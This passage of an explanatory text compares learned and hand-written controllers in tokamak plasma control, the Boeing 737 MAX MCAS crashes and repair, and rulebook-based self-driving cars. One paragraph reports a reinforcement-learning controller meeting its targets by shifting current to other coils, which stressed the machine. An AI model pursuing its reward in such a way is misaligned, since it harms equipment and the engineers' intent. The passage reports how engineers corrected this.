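The designers of the learned controller specify targets and leave the algorithm to find the voltages. For each target, the reward function converts the error x into a score between 0 and 1. Tracey, Michi and colleagues (2023), in *Towards practical reinforcement learning for tokamak magnetic control*, give a formula that amounts to

score = 2 / (1 + 19ᶻ), where z = (x − good) / (bad − good)

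with a maximum of 1. The original shape reward set "good" at 0.5 centimetres and "bad" at 5. An error of 0.5 cm or less therefore scored 1, an error of 2 cm scored 0.55, and one of 5 cm scored 0.1.

The function then combines the scores in a weighted average that gives the lowest score the most weight. In one version, each score s gets a weight of e⁻⁵ˢ. If the score is 0.9 for the current and 0.3 for the shape, the total is 0.33, whereas a plain average would be 0.6. A very accurate current therefore cannot make up for a bad shape, whereas it could in the weighted sum that Bista used for drones.

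If the simulated plasma breaches an operating limit, such as the maximum coil current, the episode ends and the policy receives a large negative reward. Degrave and colleagues also ended episodes in conditions that the simulator was known to model badly, so that the policy would learn to avoid them.

Mobileye's variance argument is weak here because an untrained policy cannot control an unstable plasma, so failures are common in training. Each failure also comes soon after the mistake that caused it. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a penalty that arrives 10 milliseconds (about 100 steps) after a mistake still has 37% of its full weight.

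The simulator calculates the balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, along with the currents in the coils, the vessel and the plasma, but it does not model how heat spreads. To prepare the policy for conditions they could not know in advance, Degrave and colleagues varied the plasma's resistance, pressure and current profile between episodes, and added sensor noise and delays. Training usually took one to three days, with 5,000 copies of the simulator running at once. They then removed the policy's randomness and compiled the network, which has about 266,000 weights, to run within 50 microseconds.

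On TCV, a conventional controller formed each plasma, then handed control to the trained network. In the first test, the network stretched the plasma, moved it 10 cm and brought it back. The typical shape error was 0.75 cm, within the 2 cm that Degrave and colleagues considered reasonable. Errors were 1.6 cm for the most stretched plasma and 1.4 cm for one with extra heating. The network also held two separate plasmas in the vessel for the full 200 milliseconds of the experiment. Degrave and colleagues write that existing methods could probably do this too, but only after a great deal of design work.

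The network also found solutions that nobody had specified. When trained only to maintain the plasma's position and current, it made the plasma round, which removed the vertical instability. But the paper's case for the method is based on flexibility rather than precision, and Tracey and colleagues acknowledge that learned controllers are less accurate than classical ones.

### Engineers correct the reward

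In some discharges, the policy met its targets by using other coils in place of one of the two main coils that drive the plasma current, which put electromagnetic forces on the machine's structure. The engineers added a reward for keeping the currents in the two main coils similar. They also found that a coil could stick at zero current when its current changed direction, because the power supply did not respond to requests for low voltages. Since this was hard to simulate, they rewarded the policy for keeping currents away from zero, and it learned to request a high voltage when a current had to cross zero.

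In both cases a person diagnosed the fault, as the ACAS X analysts did, and then changed a penalty instead of writing a rule. For the sticking coil, a rule setting a minimum voltage near zero might have been just as short. The advantage of retraining is that the algorithm adjusts the other 18 coils accordingly.

Tracey and colleagues tried to reduce the remaining errors. The original reward was at its maximum for any shape error below 0.5 cm, so reducing the error further earned no extra reward. They moved the reward's "good" threshold to zero and its "bad" threshold to 2.5 cm. In simulation, this cut the shape error on a simple holding task from 0.57 to 0.20 cm.

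The same change backfired on a harder task. The policy had to form a "snowflake", a plasma with two *X-points*, where the magnetic boundary crosses itself, and then bring these points together. Training with the stricter reward from the start raised the X-point error from 0.67 to 1.20 cm, because early attempts that missed by several centimetres scored almost nothing, which gave the algorithm little to learn from. Training with the lenient reward first and the strict one afterwards reduced the error to 0.29 cm. Extra training without the stricter reward reduced it only to 0.54 cm, so most of the improvement came from the stricter reward.

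The researchers borrowed another correction from the PID controller. The network responded only to the latest measurements, so it could not detect that the plasma current had been slightly wrong for a long time. Giving it the average error in the plasma current since the start greatly reduced this bias. The researchers also split long training episodes into three parts that the algorithm could train on separately, which cut the training time for one task from about 40 hours to 10.

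The machine did not confirm all of these gains. For the holding task, the shape errors were:

| Controller | In the simulator | On TCV |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.69 cm | 1.21 cm |
| Updated training software | 0.35 cm | 0.70 cm |
| Updated software and stricter reward | 0.18 cm | 0.86 cm |

The stricter reward halved the error in simulation but increased it on TCV. Tracey and colleagues suspect that the plasma's resistance was near the edge of the range used in training, and that the more finely tuned policy performed worse there. Each TCV figure comes from a single discharge, so the difference between 0.70 and 0.86 may be partly due to chance. Tracey and colleagues still concluded that reducing the simulated error further would bring little benefit on this task.

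With the snowflake policy, the X-point error on TCV fell to 1.74 cm, from 3.66 cm in the earlier experiment. But the vertical oscillations grew, and the plasma disrupted 0.58 seconds after the handover. The 1.74 cm figure covers only the time before the disruption.

### Penalising a predicted instability

Seo and colleagues used reinforcement learning for a different problem, avoiding tearing instabilities on DIII-D, the largest tokamak in the United States. A *tearing instability* occurs when magnetic surfaces inside the plasma break and reconnect. It is a leading cause of disruptions, and in the conditions planned for ITER it often destroys the plasma before a controller can suppress it. The controller therefore has to prevent the instability while keeping the pressure high enough for efficient fusion.

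Simulating the physics takes far too long for real-time use. Seo and colleagues therefore trained a neural network on past experiments to predict the pressure and the likelihood of tearing, T, 25 milliseconds ahead. A second network, the policy, learned by interacting with this predictor. Its reward was

R = β if T < k, and k − T otherwise

where β is the plasma's normalised pressure and k is a threshold that the designers choose. Suppose β is 2.3 and k is 0.5. At T = 0.45 the reward is 2.3, and at T = 0.55 it is −0.05. The penalty itself is tiny, but crossing the threshold forfeits the whole reward for pressure. The policy also receives this signal at every step, without waiting for a disruption, so it works like a penalty for near misses.

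The policy chose only the total power of the heating beams and one aspect of the plasma's shape. DIII-D's conventional control system turned these choices into coil currents and individual beam powers.

| Controller | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Conventional, β target of 2.3 | Tearing at 2.6 s, disruption at 3.1 s |
| Conventional, β target of 1.7 | Stable |
| Learned, k = 0.2 | Large instability at 5.5 s, then disruption |
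| Learned, k = 0.5 | Stable to the planned end |
| Learned, k = 0.7 | Stable to the planned end, at a higher predicted risk |

With k = 0.5, the learned controller also achieved more pressure over the whole discharge than the stable conventional one. The most cautious setting failed because training had left out the minimum beam power that operators set to keep the plasma in its high-confinement state. The policy kept cutting the power until it reached this minimum, so it could not cut any further when the predictor warned of an instability.

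In a fourth discharge under learned control, the system that maintains the plasma current failed for reasons unrelated to the policy, and the plasma eventually disrupted. Seo and colleagues note that all but one of the session's earlier discharges had disrupted, while only these two did afterwards. That comparison is weak because the numbers are small, nobody assigned the controllers at random, and the earlier group includes discharges in which tearing began before the learned controller took over. NEI Magazine quotes Seo as saying "we need more data" to show that the controller works in different situations.

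In a further test on 1,000 recorded plasma states, the policy lowered the predicted risk in 98.6% of the unstable cases. But the predictions came from the network that had served as the policy's training environment, so the test cannot show whether that network is wrong about some kinds of plasma. Seo and colleagues call the network a black box that cannot give the cause of an instability, which also limits what an investigator could learn after a failure.

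### Engineers correct the simulator

In later work on DIII-D, the most useful correction was to the simulator. In *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) first trained policies in a simulation without beam heating, where the plasma cooled during every episode, but on the machine the beams kept it hot. One policy held the plasma's centre in place but set the total coil current 15% too low, and the outer edge moved towards the wall.

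For the next version, Subbotin and colleagues kept the temperature constant within each episode and varied it between episodes. The new policies kept the average shape error within 1.5 cm, and changes in heating no longer visibly affected the plasma's position. They credit the simulator for the improvement, though they had also changed the reference discharge and used more starting states. The height of the X-point was still off by about 4 cm, which they attribute to a part of the plasma current that the training did not control.

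Physics simulators are less reliable for the temperature and rotation inside the plasma. In *Dynamics-Informed Adaptive Offline RL for Real-Time Tokamak Plasma Control*, Sonker, Hu and colleagues (2026) replaced the simulator with models learned from about 16,000 DIII-D discharges. This created a new mismatch, because the recorded profiles are smooth reconstructions made afterwards, while a live controller receives noisy estimates. They therefore trained another network to turn the smooth data into realistic noisy data, and trained the policy on the result. They describe their tests on the tokamak as showing feasibility.

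Data from the machine can also improve the model between experiments. In *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV* (2025), Wang, Pau and colleagues used 311 discharges, only five of them at high performance, to train a model of how TCV shuts down. They then used reinforcement learning to plan shutdowns meant to avoid several instabilities. These shutdowns left significantly less current and energy in the plasma at the end, and retraining the model on new results made them faster.

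The EXL-50U study offers the most direct comparison with a conventional controller. In seven discharges, PID controlled the vertical position for 100 milliseconds, then a frozen learned policy took over for the next 100. Average errors were similar, typically 1 to 5 millimetres, and the learned policy used less voltage every time. But PID always went first, so the plasma may have changed before the learned policy took over. In one discharge, the learned policy's control visibly worsened when the plasma current began to fall.

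Such gaps also affect controllers that engineers derive from equations. Xing and colleagues designed a linear-quadratic regulator, a standard optimal controller, from a model of one discharge and simulated it on another, where it never settled within 5 millimetres of the target. Adding an integral term, as in PID, fixed this, and a similar addition reduced the learned policy's error too.

*AI Framework for Safely Controlling Fusion* (gHale, 2026) describes PACMAN, a Princeton framework that makes split-second decisions to pursue goals that people set. It has run in five experiments on a real machine. But Xing and colleagues still list PID, or something close to it, as the everyday controller on many tokamaks.

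### From an experiment to a power plant

Several features of these experiments made a learned policy practical. The magnetic equations are well understood, and engineers already used them to design conventional controllers. The policies ran for seconds at most, often for only part of a discharge, and a conventional system started the plasma. A failure usually meant losing a discharge, and these papers discuss damage to equipment, not people.

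Degrave and colleagues tested their policies but did not prove that the policies would keep the plasma stable. They checked that every compiled network met its time limit, and ran one policy twice with similar results. The policies had learned to avoid the operating limits but were, in the researchers' words, "not guaranteed to avoid plasma disruptions". For a tokamak that cannot tolerate disruptions, the researchers recommend a separate layer of protection, such as a simpler fallback controller or an interlock. The run-time monitors in the drone experiments had the same role.

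Demonstrating a low failure rate by testing alone would take many more discharges. Ten discharges without a failure show, with 95% confidence, only that the failure rate is below about 26%, assuming that the discharges are independent and alike. Showing that it is below 1% takes about 300 discharges without a failure, and the tests must be repeated after any retraining. Conventional operation has also improved. At JET, a large European tokamak, better operating scenarios reduced the disruption rate from about 15% to below 4%.

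A power plant would be harder to control in some ways. ITER's main scenario lasts more than 300 seconds, and in Tracey's holding test the strict policy's error was already growing within one second. Shielding will also leave room for fewer sensors and coils. But a plant will run in far fewer ways than a research machine. Subbotin and colleagues suggest defining a narrow range of normal operation, training the policy for that range, and triggering the machine's protection whenever the plasma leaves it. They say this still requires faster and more accurate simulators.

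## The Boeing 737 MAX: a written rule that failed and its repair

The learned plasma controllers often failed because their designers had left something out of the simulator, and engineers who write a rule by hand can make the same kind of mistake. In October 2018 and March 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, after a short piece of control logic called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed their noses down in response to false sensor readings. Engineers had written MCAS by hand, and it did what they had specified.

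### What the rule was for

The MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and sit higher and further forward. At a high *angle of attack*, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air, they tend to push the nose up. US regulations require the control column to resist a pilot's pull firmly as the aircraft approaches a stall, where the wing loses lift, but the MAX's column felt too light. In its review of the repair, the FAA (2020) notes that airliners do not normally fly in these conditions, but that the MAX could not have met the regulations without MCAS or something similar.

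MCAS made the column heavier by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. Pilots normally adjust, or *trim*, the stabiliser with electric switches so that they do not have to hold the column by force. The original logic amounted to four steps:

1. If the autopilot is off, the flaps are up and the measured angle of attack is above a threshold, move the stabiliser nose-down by a set amount.
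2. Stop if the pilots use their trim switches.
3. Five seconds after they release the switches, go back to step 1 if the angle is still above the threshold.
4. When the angle falls below the threshold, move the stabiliser back.

Each time it activated, MCAS moved the stabiliser by at most 2.5° at 0.27° per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds. The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but MCAS used only one at a time.

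If that sensor sticks at a high value, step 4 never applies, and step 1 moves the stabiliser by the set amount from wherever it already is. If the pilots undo only 2° of each 2.5° movement, the stabiliser is 2.5° too far nose-down after five activations. Even a brief tap on the switches allows another full activation. If the pilots had never touched the switches, there would have been only one activation, but they would have had to keep pulling on the column.

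Boeing originally designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed. In March 2016 it extended the function to low speeds, where the stabiliser has to move further for the same effect. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that Boeing did not send the FAA documents detailing the increase in MCAS's power, and that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about the increase but key certification engineers did not (Los Angeles Times, *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds*, 2020).

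### The two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to the left side of a Lion Air 737 MAX. An earlier repair had left the sensor miscalibrated, so it read about 20° higher than the one on the right. MCAS activated on the next flight. According to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *Final Committee Report* (2020), a third pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's electric motor. They landed safely. The captain reported several warnings afterwards but did not mention the switches, so the next crew did not know they had been used.

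The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019) reconstructs both accidents from the flight recorders. When Lion Air flight 610 took off on 29 October 2018, the false reading set off the captain's *stick shaker*, which vibrates the column to warn of a stall. The left and right airspeed and altitude readings also disagreed. MCAS stayed inactive because the flaps were down.

Once the crew raised the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for ten seconds. The pilots trimmed it back up, and about five seconds later MCAS activated again. The crew then lowered the flaps for almost two minutes, which kept MCAS off. After they raised the flaps again, MCAS activated more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each activation but did not fully offset the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea with 189 people on board.

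Within a week, recorder data pointed to repeated MCAS activation. In an emergency directive on 7 November, the FAA told pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. It had concluded from the earlier Lion Air flight that an average crew could handle the failure with existing procedures, although the crew on that flight had help from a third pilot. The FAA also told Boeing to work on the software, but airlines flew with the original logic and new pilot instructions for the next four months.

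On 10 March 2019, shortly after Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 took off, the reading from its left sensor jumped to 74.5°, about 59° above the right sensor's. After the crew raised the flaps, MCAS trimmed the nose down for nine seconds. The captain reversed only part of this movement, and five seconds after he released the trim switches, MCAS activated again. He fully reversed the second movement, but the aircraft was still out of trim from the first.

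The crew then used the cutout switches, as the directive instructed. This stopped MCAS but also disconnected the electric trim, so the pilots had to keep pulling on the column to hold the nose up. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder logged two brief electric trim inputs, which suggests the crew had turned the power back on. Five seconds later MCAS activated again and the aircraft dived. All 157 people on board died.

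### Why the tests did not expose the flaw

Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS activated by mistake, and rated the hazard as "major", below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". A "major" rating meant that the failure would be rare and could reduce control or increase the pilots' workload. The rating mattered because regulations do not allow any single fault to have a catastrophic result.

The rating depended on four assumptions, which Boeing used for all its aircraft and which were consistent with FAA rules and guidance:

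- Pilots would readily recognise the unwanted movement and could counteract it with the normal controls.
- They would not need exceptional skill or strength.
- They would immediately trim away any extra force on the column.
- They would follow the emergency procedures they had memorised.

Boeing checked the rating in a flight simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would. Pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column get heavier and noticed the nose drop. But the test did not simulate a failed sensor, so there was no stick shaker and the instruments did not disagree. In each accident, a single false sensor reading triggered MCAS, the stick shaker and the instrument disagreements, and the stick shaker started before MCAS did. The NTSB concluded that Boeing had not adequately considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. When Boeing extended MCAS in 2016, pilots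 repeated the simulator evaluation and the rating stayed the same.

The third assumption also conflicted with the logic, which started again when the pilots released the trim switches. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), an assessment by experts from the FAA, NASA and the aviation authorities of nine other countries or regions, says that the crews' actions did not match this assumption. But the Lion Air crew trimmed the nose back up more than 20 times. For most of the flight they responded much as Boeing had expected, and each response allowed another activation.

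Verification could not expose this flaw because the requirements rested on a mistaken view of what pilots would do. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that complying with every regulation does not necessarily make a complex aircraft safe. It also found that the safety case for MCAS was scattered across many documents, and that Boeing had not consistently updated them as the design changed and had reused assumptions from an earlier aircraft. The draft pilots' manual described MCAS but the final version did not, so the FAA board responsible for pilot training was not fully aware of the function.

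An audit by the Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General (2021) found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process, but the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash.

Ordinary verification should have caught one related defect. Boeing intended every MAX to display an alert when the two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed, but the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional gauge.

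Indonesia's investigators listed nine contributing factors in the Lion Air crash, so Boeing's logic was not the only cause. The Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Archives reproduces several of them, including the missing log entries and weaknesses in the crew's flying and teamwork that instructors had noticed in training. Yet both Lion Air pilots had more than 4,000 hours on 737s. A safety assessment that relies on pilots to correct a fault has to allow for crews with ordinary weaknesses.

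### A second fault, found while testing the repair

Boeing's initial repair made MCAS use both sensors, but a single flight control computer still processed the readings. The aircraft carried two of these computers and alternated between them from flight to flight. Gates (2019) describes in *Newly stringent tests spur major software change for 737 Max* how simulator tests in June 2019 revealed the weakness of this arrangement.

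Three FAA pilots prepared to fly 33 scenarios in which a computer's processor had failed. To simulate the fault, testers flipped five bits in the processor between 0 and 1, as cosmic rays occasionally do. They chose the bits to reproduce some of what had happened in the crashes. One flipped bit falsely indicated that MCAS was active, which disabled the switches that normally stop the stabiliser when a pilot pulls the column the other way. Another moved the stabiliser nose-down, and the other three added complications.

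The pilots recovered the first time but thought the recovery had taken too long. FAA guidelines assume that a pilot begins to respond within one second in manual flight, or three seconds if the autopilot is on. When the pilots repeated the scenario and deliberately waited before responding, one of the three lost the aircraft.

Boeing had rated this fault as "major" too. After the simulated crash the rating became "catastrophic", so Boeing had to remove any possibility of the fault occurring. It had never occurred in 200 million flight hours on older 737s with the same computer, and two former Boeing engineers told Gates that five such errors at once were extremely improbable. But nobody could prove it would never happen. A narrower software change would have been enough for this fault, but Boeing decided to have the two computers check each other, which would also detect other processor failures.

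### The repaired logic

The FAA matched each problem with a change and a way to check it.

| Problem | Change | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| One false reading could activate MCAS | Compare both sensors and disable MCAS if they differ by more than 5.5° | Simulator tests with false readings |
| MCAS activated again after pilots trimmed | Allow one activation until the angle falls well below the threshold | Simulator tests with false readings |
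| Repeated movements could exceed what the column could counteract | Limit the total movement | Simulator tests with false readings |
| A computer fault could move the stabiliser | Have the second computer check each command | Simulator tests with false commands |
| Pilots faced many alerts at once | Revise or add eight procedures and require new training | Simulator sessions with airline crews |
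| The sensor alert depended on an optional gauge | Enable it on every aircraft | Analysis against the alerting rules |
| A repair shop missed a miscalibrated sensor | Add an independent check after repairs | Sensor test on each aircraft before its return |

The 5.5° threshold has to allow for normal differences between the sensors and in the airflow on either side of the aircraft. The errors in the accidents, about 20° and 59°, would both have exceeded it. If the sensors disagree by more than the threshold for a specified time, MCAS stays off for the rest of the flight.

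Smaller errors can still get through, so the software uses the middle value of three numbers: the two current readings and its own previous result. If the previous result and the right-hand reading are both 4° while a faulty left-hand sensor jumps between 3° and 8°, the middle value stays at 4°.

MCAS can still depend on a single sensor in one situation. If the electronics detect a broken circuit in one sensor, the software ignores that sensor and keeps MCAS running on the other. A second fault on the same flight could then cause a single unwanted activation of up to 2.5°. The FAA considers two independent sensor failures on one flight extremely improbable.

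The limit on total movement is a hard limit in the sense used for the drone experiments. The computer measures how far the stabiliser has moved from its position when MCAS first activated, and disables MCAS while the pilots can still keep the aircraft level with the column alone. The FAA does not expect the limit to be needed, because the other changes should prevent repeated activations. But the limit should still protect the aircraft if those changes contain a mistake.

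The second computer checks the first by repeating the stabiliser calculation from the same data. If their results disagree for a total of one second, the second computer blocks the faulty command. This protects against a failed processor but not a mistaken specification, because both computers run the same logic.

### Testing the changes

This time the tests included the failed sensor and the alerts it causes. Four airline crews flew in a simulator, each facing at least four of seven scenarios. The scenarios included a small sensor error, an error of 40° and a sensor vane that broke off during take-off. The sample was small, so even if one crew in ten would mishandle a failure, there is a 66% chance that all four would handle it correctly. The stronger evidence is that the repaired design depends less on pilots' reactions. The FAA concluded that no failure of the system that includes MCAS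 would require immediate action or exceptional skill.

Some of the changes caused new problems. During Boeing's test flights, a warning light came on because the two computers were receiving slightly different data, and Boeing had to revise the software again. Airlines are also no longer allowed to carry passengers with one of the computers out of service.

After simulator trials, the FAA rejected a proposal from other countries' regulators to let pilots silence a false stick shaker by pulling a circuit breaker. In 42 trials, FAA crews could not reach the breaker with their seat belts and shoulder harnesses properly fastened. In one case, pulling the wrong breaker stopped the shaking but created other hazards that the pilots did not immediately notice.

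The review also found a fault unrelated to the MCAS logic. Some of the stabiliser's wires were closer together than a 2007 safety rule allowed, so a short circuit might have moved the stabiliser. Boeing rerouted the wires in 12 areas of the aircraft.

An independent panel, the Technical Advisory Board, also checked the work. Its specialists came from the FAA, NASA, the US Air Force and a government transport research centre, and none had taken part in the original certification. Its final report was *Design Change to the B737 MAX Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System* (2020). The board advised the FAA, which made the decision itself. Boeing and the FAA settled the board's 11 action items before the FAA lifted the grounding. One item required Boeing to find the root cause of an error in its safety analysis.

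### What the repair cost

The FAA grounded the MAX on 13 March 2019 and lifted the order on 18 November 2020. The Washington Times (2020) called this 20-month grounding the longest of any jetliner in US history. In August 2019, Boeing still hoped for approval that October.

More than 40 FAA staff worked full-time on the review, and the agency spent over 60,000 hours on it. They analysed more than 4,000 hours of Boeing's flight and simulator tests. Levin (2020), in *Boeing crashes were the “horrific culmination” of multiple mistakes, House report says*, put Boeing's losses from the crisis in the billions of dollars, which includes much more than the cost of the engineering work.

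The central changes to MCAS can be described in a few sentences, but most of the effort went into finding what else could fail and showing regulators that the changes worked. The slow revision of TCAS was similar. A retrained controller would also have needed this kind of testing.

The FAA published its review on the day it lifted the grounding, so the review's evidence comes from analysis and tests, not from airline service. The inspector general's 2021 audit examined how the FAA certifies aircraft, not how the repaired MCAS performs. It made 14 recommendations, and the Department of Transportation OIG lists two as still open. One is for the FAA to update its rule for changes to existing aircraft designs to cover the integration of new technology.

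### Two readings of the case

Supporters of explicit fixes can point to how quickly investigators found the faulty logic and how precisely Boeing could change it. The flight recorder showed a false reading, a nose-down movement, a pilot's correction and another movement five seconds later, each of which corresponds to a line in the original logic. Regulators in several countries could examine the same changes and ask what each was for. An engineer who retrains a neural network cannot give regulators a comparable list of changes.

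Critics can answer that the original rule was just as readable. Anyone who worked through its four steps with a sensor stuck at a high value would have found the repeated activations without a simulator, yet Boeing built it and the FAA approved it. Some of the people who should have checked the logic did not have a full description of it, and the simulator tests started from a moving stabiliser instead of a failed sensor. Knowing the cause did not guarantee a good fix either. By November 2018 the FAA knew that a false reading could activate MCAS repeatedly, but its first remedy again relied on pilots to respond correctly.

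Nobody tried a learned controller on the MAX, so the case cannot show whether one would have been safer. Training one would have required simulated sensor failures and simulated pilots. If those pilots had always responded as Boeing assumed, the simulated aircraft would rarely have crashed, and the controller would have learned little from even a very large crash penalty. Learning could have been more useful for testing the written rule. A search like the one used on ACAS X, which varied the sensor readings and the pilots' reaction times, might have found the repeated activations before any passengers flew, and engineers could then have corrected the rule.

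## Self-driving firms: from written rules to learned driving

Nobody tried a learned controller on the 737 MAX, but firms have built self-driving cars using written rules or learning, and some have switched from rules to learning. Comparing the two approaches in a 2017 article for The Conversation, Sean Welsh wrote that a car using reinforcement learning gets the digital equivalent of an "ouch" when it crashes and should do better at similar junctions afterwards. NuTonomy, a company testing robotaxis in Singapore, had instead written its cars' driving rules in formal logic and ranked them. Its successor, Motional, now relies largely on learning.

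### An "ouch" or a ranked list

Welsh's example was a crash in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2017. An Uber test car was passing stopped traffic at 38 miles per hour, just under the limit, when a Honda turned across its path. The Uber car hit the Honda and a traffic light, then flipped onto its side. Nobody was hurt, and the police ticketed the Honda's driver. But the technology analyst Mike Demler argued that the Uber car should have slowed down because it was entering a junction it could not see across.

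Welsh doubted that Uber could explain why the car had kept its speed. In a neural network, the decision would come from a complex pattern of numbers, with no line of code telling the car to slow down when something blocks its view. A crash penalty would not have identified the speed as the mistake either, because it also penalizes everything the car did correctly before the crash.

NuTonomy's list began with "don't hit pedestrians", followed by other vehicles and then objects. Keeping up speed and not crossing the centre line ranked lower, and in an emergency the car would sacrifice a comfortable ride first. After one of the company's cars had a low-speed collision in October 2016, its chief operating officer, Doug Parker, said that engineers should be able to go back and ask "Did our car do the right thing in that situation" and, if it did not, find out why. He called this "very easy" with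 formal logic.

In 2016, nuTonomy's founder, Karl Iagnemma, made the opposite point about learned driving in MIT Technology Review's *If a Driverless Car Goes Bad We May Never Know Why*. He said a system that learns the whole task from examples of safe driving would be hard to examine because its output is "a fairly inscrutable function". Both men were promoting rivals to the methods they criticized, but the problem they described is real.

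A weakness in Welsh's comparison is that he knew Uber used deep learning but only assumed that its cars' driving decisions were learned. A company can use a neural network to recognise a pedestrian and an ordinary program to decide what to do next. NuTonomy did much the same, using machine learning for many tasks but not for deciding what the car ought to do.

### How a rulebook chooses

Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019), in *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, set out the mathematics behind the ranked rules on nuTonomy's cars. A *rulebook* is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule r gives every possible outcome a score for how badly it breaks that rule, with zero for no violation. Outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if

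for every rule r with r(x) > r(y), some higher-priority rule r′ has r′(x) < r′(y)

In other words, x may do worse than y on one rule only if it does better on a more important one.

In an invented example, a car is travelling at 15 metres per second (54 km/h) when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van. She is 12 metres away when the brakes respond. Braking at 8 m/s², the car would reach her at √(15² − 2 × 8 × 12), or about 5.7 m/s. The planner compares three paths, and the table's columns list the rules from most to least important.

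| Path | Speed on hitting a pedestrian | Speed on hitting a vehicle | Distance over the centre line | Peak acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brake in lane | 5.7 m/s | 0 | 0 | 8 m/s² |
| Brake and steer into the parked van | 0 | 6 m/s | 0 | 9 m/s² |
| Brake and cross the centre line | 0 | 0 | 0.9 m | 9 m/s² |

Crossing the line scores better than braking in lane on the first rule, so its worse scores on lower-ranked rules do not matter. It ties with hitting the van on the first rule and scores better on the second. The car therefore crosses the line, and an engineer can see from the log afterwards which rule decided each comparison.

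Like Mobileye's hard limits, a rulebook never lets a gain in comfort outweigh a collision. A planner that uses a rulebook can also choose a path when every available path breaks some rule, whereas one that rejects all collisions would have no path left if a collision were unavoidable.

The strict order can itself lead to bad choices. Suppose that in another scene the car has only two possible paths. If it brakes in lane, it will touch a pedestrian at 0.5 m/s, and if it crosses the line, it will hit an oncoming car head-on at 25 m/s. Because the rule against hitting pedestrians comes first, the planner chooses the head-on crash. Designers could avoid this by merging the two collision rules into one score for expected injury, but they would then have to decide how to weigh one person's injuries against another's. Uncertain predictions cause a similar problem. If one path has a one-in-a-million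 chance of hitting a pedestrian and another has two in a million, the planner chooses the first path even if it breaks every other rule, so designers have to set a threshold below which the planner ignores the difference.

The order need not rank every pair of rules. Suppose a delivery van blocks the lane, and the designers have not ranked "maintain speed" against "don't cross the centre line". Waiting breaks the first rule and overtaking breaks the second, so the rulebook gives no basis for choosing between them. If the centre-line rule ranks higher, the car waits until the van leaves. Most drivers would check the other lane and go round, but the designers would have to add a rule to permit that, and perhaps another to distinguish a parked van from a queue at a traffic light. As Welsh acknowledged, developers of a learning system do not have to code such complex hierarchies.

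Censi and colleagues also worked out which changes to a rulebook preserve the constraints that designers have already set. A new rule at the bottom, for example, applies only when two outcomes tie on all the others, so it cannot reverse an existing preference. Engineers who retrain a neural network have no such guarantee. But a rule that only breaks ties will rarely change what the car does. A rule added in the middle of the list can overturn any preference that depended on the rules below it, so the engineers have to rerun their regression tests.

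### What the software did before the Tempe death

A car whose rulebook ranks outcomes correctly can still choose badly if it predicts the wrong outcomes. On 18 March 2018, a year after the crash that Welsh discussed, another Uber test car in Tempe killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road at night. The car had recorded how it classified her, where it expected her to go and what it planned to do. Investigators used these data to compile the timeline in the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

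| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted movement | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary | None |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between the two above | None |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary | None |
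| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plan to steer round her |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Suppress braking for one second |
| 0.2 | 40 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sound an alert and begin to slow gradually |
| 0.02 | 39 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

The car detected her in plenty of time but never predicted that she would cross its path. Its software predicted an object's movement partly from a "goal" that depended on how it had classified the object. It predicted that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lanes, and it treated unknown objects as stationary. A pedestrian away from a crossing had no goal, so the software could predict her crossing only by tracking her movement while it continued to classify her as a pedestrian. It never classified her as one, and each time her classification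 changed, it discarded her previous positions and treated her as a new object.

Each of these choices might look reasonable separately, but together they made the software repeatedly lose track of her movement towards the car's lane. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times. The company knew that people crossed roads away from crossings, because it trained its operators with motorised dummies that did so, but it had not built the same expectation into the software.

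The braking rules made things worse. The software defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², or a change in braking faster than 5 m/s³, to avoid a collision. In an emergency it suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over, but it did not warn the operator when the delay began. Uber had added the delay because false alarms might cause violent braking. If the car could still avoid the collision within the limits after that second, it braked as hard as they allowed. If it could not, it only slowed gradually and sounded an alert, so it braked least in the most serious emergencies.

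The operator had been streaming a video on her phone throughout the trip. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause, and calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to start reacting in time to prevent the crash. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of operators. As with MCAS, the designers had relied on a person to correct the software's mistakes. The investigators noted that people monitor automation very poorly, particularly when it rarely fails.

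### What Uber changed

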